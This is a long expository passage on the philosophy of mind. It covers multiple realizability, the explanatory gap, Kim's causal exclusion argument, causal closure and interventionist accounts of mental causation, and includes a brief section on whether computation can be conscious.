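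Fodor answered in 1997 that psychologists evidently do find regularities that hold across differently built creatures, even if it is puzzling that they do. Kim's approach also has trouble if the physical states vary within a species. People recover abilities after strokes by using other parts of the brain, so a reduction might have to be specific to one person at one time. It would then have little of the generality that made the gas law worth deriving. Neuroscientists worry less about this in practice, since experiments on rats would be of little use to medicine if brains varied that much.

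Multiple realizability is a problem for two-way bridge laws in particular. To derive an octopus's pain from its physical state, a biologist only needs to know that this state is sufficient for pain, even if other creatures in pain are in different states. Similarly, the same calculation yields the temperature of helium and neon at 300 K, although the two gases differ in almost every atomic detail. But the biologist lacks an account of why the octopus's state is sufficient for pain.

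### Davidson's argument against strict laws

Davidson had a different reason for thinking that no one would find strict bridge laws. His view, anomalous monism, combines three claims that seem inconsistent: mental events cause physical events and vice versa; wherever one event causes another, a strict law, one without exceptions, covers them; and no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. Davidson reconciled them by noting that a law covers an event only under some description. If a decision causes an arm to rise, a strict law must cover both events. Since no strict law mentions decisions, the law must cover the decision under a physical description. So the decision is a physical event, though nobody can deduce from physics that it is a decision.

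Davidson based the third claim on how people ascribe beliefs and desires. If a man picks up his umbrella, we might conclude that he thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. If he then leaves the umbrella open on the lawn, we revise both ascriptions, perhaps deciding that he wants to shade a plant. We keep adjusting the whole set of ascriptions so that he seems reasonably consistent and rational. Rationality plays no such role in physical measurements, such as the length of a table. According to Davidson, a strict bridge law would let us determine what the man believed from a brain scan, even if that belief made no sense given everything else he thought and did. Davidson argued that we would then no longer be talking about belief.

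Even if this is right, it does not cover pains and itches, which don't need to be consistent with anything. It also rules out only laws without exceptions. Fodor pointed out that nearly all laws outside basic physics have exceptions, and a bridge law that held 99% of the time would still be a remarkable discovery. But we would have discovered only that the mental and physical states go together, and we would still need an explanation of why they do.

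### Kim's functional reduction

Kim eventually gave up on bridge laws too. He proposed replacing the bridge law with a definition, an approach that PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, credits to a 1998 work. The approach has three steps, and memory storage is a useful example.

The first step is to define the state by its causal role. A memory trace, for example, is whatever lasting change from an experience later lets an animal act on what it learned. A rat placed in a pool of cloudy water swims around until it bumps into a hidden platform. After a few days of practice it heads straight for the platform, so something in the rat must be storing the location.

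The second step is to find what fills the role. The leading candidate is a change in the strength of synapses (the junctions between neurons), including many in the hippocampus. In 1986, Richard Morris and colleagues gave rats a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many synapses need in order to strengthen. The rats were much worse at learning where the platform was.

The third step is to explain how the filler does the job. An NMDA receptor lets calcium into the receiving neuron only if the sending neuron has just released its transmitter and the receiving neuron is already active. The calcium sets off reactions that add receptors of another type to the synapse, so from then on the same signal produces a larger response. On the standard account, cells that were active together at the platform later tend to reactivate each other when the rat sees the same landmarks.

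The third step is unfinished. Neuroscientists know far less about how the reactivated cells guide the rat's swimming, or how a trace outlasts its proteins. But no bridge law is missing. The change in the synapses is a memory trace because it does what a memory trace does, just as mean kinetic energy does what temperature does. Multiple realizability also stops being an obstacle, because a biologist who repeats the second step in bees will arrive at the mushroom bodies and can explain how they do the same job.

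Kim thought that beliefs, desires and memories could be reduced this way, since each is defined by what it does. To believe that there is milk in the fridge is, very roughly, to be in a state that normally results from seeing milk there and that sends you to the fridge when you want some. Critics doubt that the first step is as easy as it looks. The definition of a memory trace includes "what it learned", a mental term that someone still has to replace with a description of causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the worry that scientists may be unable in practice to specify such causal roles using only the terms of lower-level theories. Davidson's example of the man with the umbrella suggests how long the specification of a single belief might get.

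Kim held that the first step is impossible for felt qualities. Pain does have a role, since injuries cause it and it makes people wince and nurse the injury. But imagine a woman to whom strawberries look the way grass looks to everyone else, and vice versa. She still learned to call strawberries "red", and she stops at red lights. Her experience of strawberries plays the usual role but has a different quality, so if she is possible, the role can't define the quality. Kim concluded in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005) that reduction can account for the differences between experiences, because they let drivers tell red from green, but not for how each experience feels. Some physicalists reply that she isn't possible. Red seems warm and alarming and stands out against leaves, and they think that if someone matched other people in every such reaction and association, no further quality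 of her experience could differ from theirs.

### The explanatory gap

Joseph Levine named this problem the explanatory gap in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983); "qualia" are the felt qualities of experience. He compared two statements, "Pain is the firing of C-fibers" and "Heat is the motion of molecules". (C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry some pain signals towards the spinal cord. Philosophers use them as a stand-in for whatever the real neural basis of pain is.)

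Levine started from an argument by Saul Kripke about two statements, that heat is the motion of molecules and that pain is the firing of C-fibres. Kripke held that if either statement is true, it could not have been false, although both seem as if they could have been. He could explain this illusion for heat, because people who think they are imagining heat without moving molecules are really imagining something else that causes the same feeling of warmth. That explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke took this as an argument against the identity of pain with C-fibre firing. Levine drew the weaker conclusion that pain might be C-fibre firing, but that the firing would not explain how pain feels. The motion of molecules accounts for everything we knew heat to do, such as melting ice and warming hands. C-fibre firing may account for the way a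 burned hand jerks back, but nothing about it seems to explain why it would feel like pain rather than an itch.

Levine's later paper, *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, used water and H₂O for the contrast. A chemist can explain why water boils at 100°C at sea level. Heating makes the molecules move faster, and more of them escape as vapour. At 100°C, the vapour pressure equals the air pressure, so bubbles can form inside the liquid without being crushed. Once we know this, it makes no sense to wonder why the water is boiling.

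Max Seeger traced this example through Levine's writings and found two versions of the argument. In the earlier one, the chemist's explanation is a deduction that relies on an analysis of concepts such as "water" and "boiling". In the later one, which drops this analysis, scientists accept that water is H₂O because of how much the claim explains. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, Levine has become more doubtful about physicalism and has moved towards the view that experience is a basic addition to the physical world.

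### Must the explanation be a deduction?

The gap would be much less worrying if the chemist couldn't strictly deduce facts about water either. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that this is the case. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, replied that facts about water follow a priori from more basic facts, meaning that someone who knew the basic facts and had the concept of water could work out the rest without any further observation. They put four things into the base:

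- *P*: all the truths of a completed microphysics, including its laws.
- *Q*: all the truths about what every conscious being experiences.
- *T*: a statement that there is nothing else in the world beyond what *P* and *Q* require.
- *I*: a "you are here" marker, which identifies the person doing the reasoning and the present time.

They claim that for an ordinary truth *M*, such as "water boils at 100°C", anyone who reasoned well enough could know "if *PQTI*, then *M*" a priori. They include *Q* because people recognise water partly by how it looks and feels, and they take no position on whether *Q* could be derived from *P* alone.

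An ideal reasoner would first use the position, speed and mass of every particle to work out how larger bodies of matter are built, move and behave, which is only a change of scale. She would then apply her ordinary concepts. For example, if she knows that clusters of H₂O fill the lakes around her, fall as rain and look clear, she can tell that they are water.

A person can derive facts about water from physical facts without a definition of "water". Chalmers and Jackson illustrate this with an example from Edmund Gettier's work on knowledge. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so the either-or statement is true by luck. Most readers can tell that Smith doesn't *know* it, even though philosophers have failed for decades to define knowledge.

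Block and Stalnaker imagine a woman who has never heard that water consists of molecules. She receives a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of boiling H₂O. She can't deduce that the description is of boiling water because, for all she knows, the liquid around her is the XYZ of Twin Earth. They also imagine that a nonphysical substance, "ghost heat", exists alongside molecular motion and does everything it does. There would then be two kinds of heat, and physics doesn't rule this out. Chalmers and Jackson answer that the woman can use *I* to identify which surroundings the theory describes, and that *T* excludes ghost heat. Both answers succeed, but only because the base includes more than physics. Chalmers and Jackson accept this and consider *T* and *I* minor additions.

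Block and Stalnaker also make an objection that is harder to answer. They argue that people who decide from an armchair what would count as water are drawing on what their scientific culture has taught them, such as a preference for simple theories, so their judgement isn't really a priori. When scientists found several diseases behind the symptoms called "rheumatism", the word came to stand for the syndrome. Chalmers and Jackson concede that the old concept may not have settled the matter and that people sometimes refine a word's meaning after a discovery. But they insist that background beliefs never justify the final step, because either *PQTI* already implies the belief (for instance, that the world is fairly simple) or the belief only helped cause people to have the concept.

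It is plausible that a reasoner could deduce the facts about water from physical facts, but nobody can test this. She would have to take in every particle in the universe, and Chalmers and Jackson have to imagine a supercomputer and a virtual-reality device to help her. It is hard for us to judge whether she would still need some hunch picked up from experience. Even if they are right that the deduction exists, no human could carry it out. Chemists, by contrast, understood boiling by finding out which few facts about molecules mattered.

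### Identities without explanations

Many physicalists think the demand for a deduction is misguided. Block and Stalnaker write that "Identities don't have explanations". We can ask why Samuel Clemens used the name "Mark Twain", or how anyone found out, but not why Clemens *was* Twain, because they were the same man. Likewise, if pain is C-fibre firing, it makes no sense to ask why the two occur together, because they are the same thing. On this view, scientists should accept the identity if it helps explain other things, such as how pain can make a hand move.

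Chalmers and Jackson agree that nothing causes an identity to hold. But someone who knew who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, under what name, and what his parents called him could work out that Twain was Clemens. Someone who knew everything DNA does in reproduction and development could work out that genes are made of it. If nobody can work out in the same way that C-fibre firing is pain, an explanation of pain has to assume that identity as an extra premise, just as a dualist's explanation has to assume a basic law linking mind and brain. Both the identity theory and dualism would then leave the link between C-fibre firing and pain unexplained, though they disagree about what exists.

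Chalmers and Jackson go further and argue that physicalism is false if no such deduction exists, because a link that can't be deduced from anything else would be a fundamental law. That step is more disputed, since many physicalists accept that no one could deduce pain from neurons but still hold that pain is physical. They think the deduction fails because we have two very different ways of thinking about the same state.

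In *Why Are Mind-Brain Identities Peculiar?*, Papineau rejects the explanations that Kripke, Levine, and Chalmers and Jackson give for why mind–brain identities seem odd. He thinks they seem odd because people have a stubborn intuition that dualism is true, even when they officially reject it. If so, someone who fully believed that pain was C-fibre firing would feel no more of a gap than someone who knows that Twain was Clemens. This may well explain why the question keeps bothering people, but it doesn't help anyone work out from a description of neurons what an experience is like.

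A bare identity between pain and C-fibre firing would also be of little use to a biologist studying an octopus. She can search for the animal's memory traces by looking for whatever stores what it has learned. But if all she knows about the feeling of pain is that in humans it is identical to C-fibre firing, and the octopus has no such firing, she can't tell whether it feels pain in some other way or not at all.

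## If every physical effect has a physical cause, what is left for a mental state to cause?

An octopus that jerks its arm away from a sharp rock seems to do so because the rock hurts it. A physiologist could explain the movement by tracing signals from the skin through the nerves to the muscles, without mentioning pain. If her explanation is complete, it is hard to see what the pain contributes.

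Philosophers first had this problem with souls. In 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how an immaterial soul could move a body, since bodies move when something pushes them and a soul can't touch anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) explains that most philosophers have since stopped believing in souls, but that a similar problem has arisen for mental properties. Its best-known version is Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument against nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend wholly on physical ones without being identical to them.

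### Kim's exclusion argument

The argument has four premises:

- Supervenience: every mental state has a physical base that guarantees it.
- Non-identity: a mental state and its physical base are two different things.
- Causal closure: every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- No systematic overdetermination: effects don't routinely have two separate causes, each of them sufficient.

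Bernstein gives a typical example of overdetermination in *Overdetermination Underdetermined*. Billy and Suzy each throw a rock at a window, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either one alone would have shattered it. This may happen now and then, but it would be very strange if every broken window broke this way.

Suppose a woman at a meeting wants a motion to pass. When the chair calls for a show of hands, her wish leads her to decide to raise her arm, and her arm goes up. Let P₁ be the physical base of her wish and P₂ the physical base of her decision.

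Kim begins with the step from the wish to the decision, where one mental state seems to cause another. The decision supervenes on P₂, so once P₂ is present she must have decided, whatever happened beforehand. Her wish can therefore cause the decision only by causing P₂, just as an artist can make a dot-matrix picture symmetrical only by changing the dots. So if mental states cause other mental states, they must also cause physical ones.

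In the second stage, Kim considers what causes P₂. P₂ is a physical event, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause, and the obvious candidate is P₁. The wish isn't identical to P₁, so if the wish also caused P₂, P₂ would have two sufficient causes. The same would be true of every other physical event that a mental state caused, which would be systematic overdetermination. Kim concludes that P₁ causes P₂ and the wish doesn't, so the wish doesn't cause the decision either.

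Her arm's rising is already a physical event, so only the second stage is needed. P₂ is enough to cause the signals that contract her shoulder muscles, which leaves nothing for the decision to cause. The wish, the decision and the movement still occur in the right order, but the wish doesn't cause the decision, just as a car's shadow at one lamp post doesn't cause its shadow at the next.

Kim wanted physicalists to give up non-identity, not to conclude that wishes cause nothing. According to *Emerging from the Causal Drain* (Corry, 2013), if the argument works, the higher-level properties of nonreductive physicalism are either identical to lower-level physical properties or causally inert.

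The argument assumes that one sufficient cause leaves no room for another. Kim wrote in 1991 that an event can have "at most one complete and independent causal explanation" (quoted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*). A critic will point out that the wish isn't independent of P₁. Kim also claimed that his argument uses an intuitive understanding of causation. In *Experiments on causal exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo tested in three experiments whether laypeople share this understanding, and found little support for his claim. Laypeople could be wrong about causation, but Kim can't present his principle as common sense.

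### The evidence for causal closure

Nonreductive physicalists accept closure, so they can't easily escape the argument by denying it. Dualists can, and whether they should depends on the evidence.

Closure says that physical causes are always enough to produce physical effects, not that nonphysical things never affect physical ones. It doesn't have to assume determinism either. In *The Metaphysics of Emergence* (2005), O'Connor and Wong state it in terms of chance: prior physical events and laws alone fix the objective probability of every physical event. On this version, a soul can't make a radium atom more likely to decay today, even if nothing determines when the atom decays.

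One argument for closure is that a soul that moved something in the brain would add energy there, violating the conservation of energy. But a soul might not need to supply any. Raising the centre of mass of a 3.5-kilogram arm by 40 centimetres takes 3.5 × 9.8 × 0.4 ≈ 14 joules, which the woman's muscles get from food. The soul would only have to influence which neurons fire. C. D. Broad suggested in 1925 that it could do so by redistributing the brain's energy without changing the total. W. D. Hart instead proposed a psychic energy that minds and bodies exchange without overall loss or gain.

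Averill and Keating identified a more general difficulty in 1981. Refuting the dualist requires a conservation law weak enough for experiments to have confirmed it but strong enough to exclude souls, and they argued that no conservation law is both. For example, physicists have good evidence that energy stays constant in a system that nothing outside affects. But if souls act on brains, a brain isn't such a system, so the law doesn't apply to it.

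The "no-gap" argument avoids this difficulty because it relies on the record of science as a whole. Physicists have found the causes of many kinds of physical events without ever needing a distinctively mental force. Their account still has gaps, but it seems very unlikely that they will need mental forces to fill them. Some philosophers make the same argument about neurophysiology, which is more relevant here because physicists rarely do experiments on people making decisions. Neuroscientists can explain how an impulse travels along a nerve fibre and how a synapse passes it on without referring to mental states.

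Not everyone finds this convincing. Robin Hendry sees signs in chemistry that wholes affect their parts in ways that the parts alone don't account for, and Henry Stapp thinks that modern physics leaves causal gaps for the mind to fill. Lynne Rudder Baker argues that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are better established than any abstract principle, so if closure threatens them, we should reject closure. But closure threatens them only in combination with Kim's other premises, and she could reject one of those instead. The no-gap argument seems to need only one qualification, which is that the evidence for it is good but not conclusive. Nobody has followed a decision neuron by neuron from the wish to the raised arm, so the evidence consists of many successes in explaining small parts of the process, with no known exception.

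### Identifying the mental with the physical

If the woman's decision and P₂ are the same event, the problem disappears because there is only one cause. Similarly, *Huckleberry Finn* has one author, whether we call him Mark Twain or Samuel Clemens.

Multiple realizability is the obvious obstacle, since an octopus that decides to grab a crab has nothing like P₂ in its body. Kim's species-by-species approach avoids this problem, but it implies that a person and an octopus in pain do not share a property called pain, although their states may still be similar.

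Another option is to identify particular mental instances, rather than general kinds, with physical ones. This woman's decision is this occurrence of P₂, while someone else's decision is an occurrence of something else. Kim held in any case that an instance of a mental property has exactly the same causal powers as its physical realizer. In a passage quoted in *Causal Inheritance*, he says the alternative would be powers that "magically emerge at a higher level".

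Davidson also identifies individual mental events with physical ones, and an old worry about his view applies here. Even if the decision is P₂, it may raise the arm only because of its physical features, not because it is a decision. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano's singing shatters a glass. The sounds she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered even if they had meant something else or nothing. Identifying the decision with P₂ guarantees that something mental causes the arm to rise, but not that its being mental makes any difference to the effect.

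### Harmless overdetermination

Other philosophers accept that the decision and P₂ are both sufficient causes but deny that this is a problem. P₂ guarantees the decision, so it is no coincidence that the two agree. It would be an incredible coincidence if a soul and a brain separately caused every action and always agreed.

Bernstein illustrates the difference with imaginary scissors. We can snip Billy's throw out of the story and leave Suzy's rock to break the window, but we can't snip out the particles that make up Suzy's rock and leave the rock. Similarly, we can't remove the decision and leave P₂, because P₂ guarantees the decision.

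But Bernstein thinks pointing to this difference doesn't solve much, because defenders also have to say what is wrong with overdetermination. One problem is that we can't tell what each cause contributes. Two rocks hit a window harder than one does, so each makes a difference to how the glass breaks. If the decision and P₂ both push the woman's neurons, we should expect more push than P₂ gives alone, and there isn't any. Bernstein has in mind causes that transfer something like force or energy. The objection is weaker if causing something only means making a difference to whether it happens. Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, argues on this basis that a headache can cause someone's hand to move towards an aspirin.

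Kim instead objected that if the decision is sufficient by itself, it ought to raise the arm even without P₂, and then a physical event would occur with no sufficient physical cause. A nonreductive physicalist has a good answer, which is that without P₂ the decision would need some other physical base, and that base could raise the arm.

Some philosophers try to avoid overdetermination by dividing up the effect. They say the decision explains why the woman raised her arm at all, and P₂ explains why her hand followed the exact path it did. This fits how we ordinarily explain actions, but it doesn't remove the second cause. Any movement along that path must be a raising of the arm, so when P₂ produces the path, it also guarantees what the decision was supposed to explain.

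### Red and scarlet

In 1992, Stephen Yablo proposed that mental properties relate to physical ones as red relates to scarlet. Philosophers call red a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates, because being scarlet is a specific way of being red. Everything scarlet is red, but a red thing may be crimson instead. On his view, every creature whose C-fibres are firing would be in pain, but a creature could also be in pain through a different physical state. In the three-neuron example, A and B firing without C is one specific way for at least two neurons to fire.

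Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at anything red. She sees a scarlet patch and pecks. The patch's being scarlet does not rule out its redness as a cause of the peck. If anything, its redness is the better explanation, since she would have pecked at a crimson patch too. Yablo thought that a decision's neural base likewise does not rule out the decision as a cause.

*Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship* (2025) discusses a serious objection to this proposal. Calling a thing "red" leaves open which shade it is, but the pain of a particular migraine already seems fully specific, and it is unclear what a more specific version of it would be. If a felt quality can't be made more specific, it isn't a determinable, so C-fibre firing can't be one of its determinates.

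Jessica Wilson replies that the pain could have a physical dimension as well as a felt one. If we describe a colour only by its brightness and saturation, we can make the description more specific by adding a hue. In the same way, two people could have pains that feel exactly alike, and we could describe each more specifically by saying which neurons are firing. Wilson argues that someone who rules this out is assuming that Yablo is wrong.

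This is a fair reply to the objection, but it doesn't give any reason to think that pain has a physical dimension. Anyone who understands the word "scarlet" knows that scarlet is a way of being red, but nobody can tell from a description of C-fibres that their firing is a way of being in pain. Yablo's proposal explains how pain could cause a wince if C-fibre firing is a way of being in pain, but we still need an account of why it is.

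The 2025 article then reverses the proposal and treats the physical property as the determinable and the felt quality as the determinate, so the experience of red would be a specific way of having a certain neural property. This would explain why Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen colour, can't work out what red looks like. Similarly, someone who knows only that a shape is a triangle can't work out that it is isosceles. The felt quality and the neural property wouldn't compete as causes, for the same reason that red and scarlet don't.

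But the reversal seems to allow two people with the same neural property to differ in what they feel, just as two triangles can differ in whether they are isosceles. If it does, felt qualities don't supervene on the properties that neuroscientists describe. The article counts felt qualities as physical properties themselves, but that won't satisfy a physicalist who hoped to find pain in the neuroscientist's description.

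Sydney Shoemaker, and Wilson in other work, make a similar point about causal powers. If all of a decision's causal powers are among P₂'s, the decision's causal contribution is part of P₂'s. When a man steps on a woman's toe, he and his foot both hurt her, but nobody worries about overdetermination. Bernstein counts Shoemaker's view as reductive because it contains only one set of causal powers. That seems right with respect to causation, since the view gives the decision no power that P₂ lacks.

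### Accepting that mental states cause nothing

Epiphenomenalists accept Kim's reasoning and still hold that mental states are not identical to physical states. They think brain states cause mental states, but mental states cause nothing. T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which is powered by the engine but doesn't help drive it.

Some psychologists think experiments support a version of this view. In Benjamin Libet's studies in the 1980s, people flicked their wrists whenever they liked and reported when they first felt the urge. Electrical activity in their brains began to build up about a third of a second before the time they reported. Daniel Wegner drew on such results to argue that unconscious processes cause our actions and that conscious will is an illusion. But even if unconscious activity produces an urge, the urge might still help to produce the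 movement. The results also concern only conscious urges, whereas Kim's argument applies equally to unconscious beliefs and desires.

Epiphenomenalism makes it hard to see how anyone does anything. If the woman's wish played no part in raising her arm, it is doubtful that she voted, even though her arm went up. Reports of experience also become puzzling. A man who says "my tooth hurts" would be saying so because of his neurons and not because of the pain, and an epiphenomenalist would have written her book about pain without any pain having influenced it. She can reply that the neurons cause both the pain and the report, so the two still match. But she must then explain why those neurons produce pain rather than some other feeling or none, and until she does, the match will look like luck. Intelligible supervenience, discussed earlier, is an attempt to explain this without giving the pain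 a causal role.

Kim himself ended up close to epiphenomenalism about felt qualities, since he thought that functional reduction couldn't capture them.

### Exclusion beyond the mind

Kim's argument threatens the causal power of any property that different physical states can realise, such as being a volcano or a predator, not just mental ones. Fodor and Baker find this reassuring, because they think volcanoes obviously destroy towns and so something must be wrong with the argument. Kim agrees that mental states cause things, but he says the question is how they can, which the volcano example doesn't answer.

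Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, applies similar reasoning to computation. He works at Google DeepMind but states that his findings don't reflect his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026). He points out that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and that it would switch in the same way if the symbol it carried stood for nothing. The symbol's meaning therefore causes nothing. Citing Kim on causal closure, Lerchner adds that an experience can cause someone to say "I am in pain" only if the experience is physical. He concludes that running a program could not make a machine conscious, though its physical constitution might.

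But a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner can say that in a brain the experience is part of the physical process, so it does cause things. A defender of conscious computers can say the same about computation. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that what matters is a system's own causal organisation, including how its internal states would respond to interventions, and not the labels an observer attaches to them. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) replies in Lerchner's defence that someone still has to decide which physical systems count as having the same organisation. Causal closure can't settle that dispute, because both sides accept that the machine's physical states cause everything it does.

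### Whether causation drains away

Ned Block objected that Kim's argument, if it works at all, rules out more than mental causation. On that argument, the decision loses its causal role to a state of the woman's neurons. But that state supervenes on what her molecules are doing, so it should lose its role to them, and the molecules should lose theirs to atoms, electrons and quarks. If there is a lowest level, all causation happens there. If there isn't, every level loses its causal role to the one below, and nothing causes anything.

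Kim responded in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* (2003). In earlier work, he had distinguished the relation between two properties of one thing from the relation between a thing's properties and those of its parts. The decision and P₂ both belong to the woman, so they compete as causes. A ten-kilogram table, by contrast, has a mass that none of its molecules has, and it can break a toe, which none of them could do. So its causal powers don't simply pass down to its parts. Kim also argued that identities stop the drain. If having a mass of ten kilograms just is having parts with certain masses, there is only one property, so causal power can't drain from it to another.

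Critics answer that the table's mass still supervenes on the masses of its parts, and the first stage of Kim's argument requires only supervenience. The appeal to identity is more promising, but it faces the same obstacle as before, because a table could weigh ten kilograms with quite different parts. Its mass therefore isn't identical to any one arrangement of them. Kim can identify this table's having that mass with its having these parts, but nonreductive physicalists can then ask why a decision shouldn't be treated the same way.

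Block's objection would matter less if physicists had found the lowest level. In *Is There a Fundamental Level?* (2003), Jonathan Schaffer considered whether they have. Chemists once thought that atoms had no parts. Physicists then found electrons, protons and neutrons, and later discovered that protons and neutrons consist of quarks. The series may end with quarks and electrons, or it may never end. Schaffer concluded that the evidence so far supports neither answer. He also thought that if there is no lowest level, we have no reason to treat any level as more real than the others, and that people and their minds can then be causes just as particles can.

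A defender of Kim could reply that everything might supervene on one level even if smaller parts continued below it forever. That may be true, but the result is still odd, because whether a woman's decision can raise her arm shouldn't depend on whether quarks have parts.

### Russell's doubts about causes in physics

Bertrand Russell went further in 1913 and argued that advanced physics contains no causes. He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age".

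One of his reasons was that only the state of an enormous region of the world can guarantee a later event. Suppose the woman's arm rises a fifth of a second after P₂. In that time, someone could grab her wrist, or the ceiling could fall in, so a cause that guarantees the movement has to rule out all such interference. Since nothing travels faster than light, interference could come from up to 60,000 kilometres away, and a sufficient cause therefore includes the state of everything within that distance. A state that detailed will almost certainly never occur twice, so it can't be the repeatable kind of cause people look for when they say that the same cause always has the same effect.

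Russell also noticed that the equations of physics don't single out causes. If a ball thrown straight up is momentarily at rest 20 metres above the ground, its height *t* seconds before or after that moment is 20 − 5*t*² metres, rounding the acceleration due to gravity to 10 metres per second squared. The ball is therefore at 15 metres both one second earlier and one second later. The equation lets us calculate the past from the present just as easily as the future, and nothing in it marks the earlier state as producing the later one.

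If Russell is right, Kim's argument has a problem. P₂ was supposed to exclude the decision as a cause because P₂ was sufficient for the arm to rise, but by the standards of fundamental physics it isn't sufficient. Kim could say that the whole enormous state is the sufficient cause and still leaves nothing for the decision to cause. But then it leaves nothing for P₂ to cause either. The argument would then shift causation from local events to states that include their surroundings, as well as from larger things to the particles that make them up.

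John Norton defended a view like Russell's in *Causation as Folk Science* (2003). He described a dome shaped so that, under Newton's equations, a ball at rest on top could start to slide at any moment without anything setting it off. Norton thinks causes are useful in limited settings, much as engineers can still treat heat as a fluid for some purposes, but that they aren't fundamental. His dome is an idealisation that nobody could build out of atoms, so it shows what Newton's equations permit rather than what actually happens.

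Mathias Frisch disagrees, arguing in *Causal Reasoning in Physics* (2014) that physicists do rely on causal assumptions. For instance, they expect waves to spread outwards from a source, although the equations also allow waves that converge on it. Antony Eagle thinks that Russell's explicit arguments fail once we stop requiring causes to determine their effects. But he finds a version of the exclusion problem underlying them, and answers it with a pragmatic account that partly vindicates causal explanations in everyday life and science.

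In 1979, Nancy Cartwright gave what is probably the best reason for keeping the idea of causes. People who bought life insurance from a certain company for teachers tended to live longer than average, but buying a policy wouldn't have lengthened anyone's life. To tell which strategies work, we need to know what causes what, and correlations alone aren't enough. By that standard, the woman's decision has a good claim to be a cause, because persuading her to change her mind is an effective way to keep her arm down.

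## Can a coarser description give the better causal explanation?

Someone could keep the woman's arm down by changing her mind, or an anaesthetist could do it by numbing the right nerves. Both strategies work, so her decision and her neural activity both look like causes, though they are described at very different levels of detail. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward built this link between causes and effective strategies into a general theory called interventionism. Several philosophers have since used it to argue that the coarser description sometimes gives the better causal explanation.

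### Causes that make a difference

According to interventionism, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while the other relevant variables stay fixed. A falling barometer doesn't cause storms, for example, because pushing its needle down by hand doesn't bring one on. An intervention must meet four conditions on Woodward's definition, which Baumgartner's *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* quotes in full. Suppose doctors toss a coin to decide which patients get a new drug. The toss must affect whether a patient takes the drug. It must override all other influences on whether they take it, so that keen patients can't get hold of the drug anyway. It must affect recovery only through the drug, which is why the other patients get a placebo. And it must not be correlated with any other cause of recovery, such as youth.

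Stephen Yablo credited his pigeon's peck to the patch's redness, not its scarlet shade, because he thought a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning neither too specific nor too general. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this into two conditions. A property F makes a difference to a property G if, in all relevantly similar situations:

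- whenever F is present, G is present;
- whenever F is absent, G is absent.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150. Of three ways to describe the cause, only "she took at least 150 milligrams" has the right level of detail. "She took exactly 150 milligrams" is too specific, because 200 would also have cured her, and "she took more than 50 milligrams" is too general, because she would have stayed ill if she had taken 100.

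List and Menzies apply this to an experiment that Woodward had discussed. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A computer program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can have the same average rate. List and Menzies argue that the monkey's intention caused the reach and the exact sequence of firing didn't, since another sequence that realised the same intention would have led to the same movement. The recordings are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the program was wrong about a third of the time and nobody replaced one sequence with another.

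Kim would say that this changes the subject, because he thought of causing as producing, which he considered a stronger relation than dependence. List and Menzies reply that he never explained what production is. If it only means that the cause guarantees the effect, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill causes himself not to get pregnant. This is a good reason not to equate causing with guaranteeing, but Kim could answer that neurons pass signals to muscles, whereas the man's pill does nothing that prevents a pregnancy.

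### Which alternatives count as nearest

In the three-neuron example, suppose A and B are firing and C is silent, so M is present and the output neuron fires. The output neuron would still have fired if A and C had fired instead, but not if M had been absent. So M seems to be the cause, and "A and B are firing" seems too specific, like "exactly 150 milligrams".

But silencing A alone also stops the output. The second condition asks what would have happened if A and B had not both been firing, and the answer depends on how we imagine that. List and Menzies follow David Lewis, who held that "if F had been absent, G would have been absent" is true if G is absent from the nearest possible worlds without F, meaning those most similar to the actual one. We can measure similarity in at least two ways:

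| What counts as a small change | Nearest cases without both A and B | Output | What makes a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping one firing neuron for another | A and C fire, or B and C fire | fires | M only |
| Switching a single neuron | A alone fires, or B alone fires | silent | M, and also "A and B are firing" |

List and Menzies prove a general version of this. Suppose a mental property makes a difference to some behaviour. It then excludes its physical realizer as a cause if and only if the behaviour still occurs in some of the nearest worlds where a different realizer replaces that one. They call such a causal relation realization-insensitive. In the first row of the table, M's relation to the output is realization-insensitive, so M is the only difference-maker. In the second row, none of the nearest alternatives contains M, so both M and its realizer make a difference. Kim's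 principle that a physical cause excludes a mental one therefore holds in some systems but not others, so it is not a truth of logic. In some systems, the mental cause excludes the physical one instead.

The finer description can also give the better causal explanation, as Kim expected. If a trainer had taught the pigeon to peck only at crimson, the target's being crimson, rather than its being red, would make the difference to whether the pigeon pecked. Similarly, the rewired circuit's output copies A, so it stays silent when only B and C are firing, even though M is present.

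List and Menzies defend the first way of measuring similarity by appealing to how people use the word "cause". Lewis imagined writing a letter of recommendation that won someone a job. The losing candidate moved to another city, met her husband there and had children, and one of her descendants later died. Without the letter, that descendant would never have lived and so never have died. Yet we hesitate to say that the letter caused the death, because almost any small change along the way would have broken the connection. List and Menzies think scientists who study minds or economies likewise want causal relations that still hold when the physical details change.

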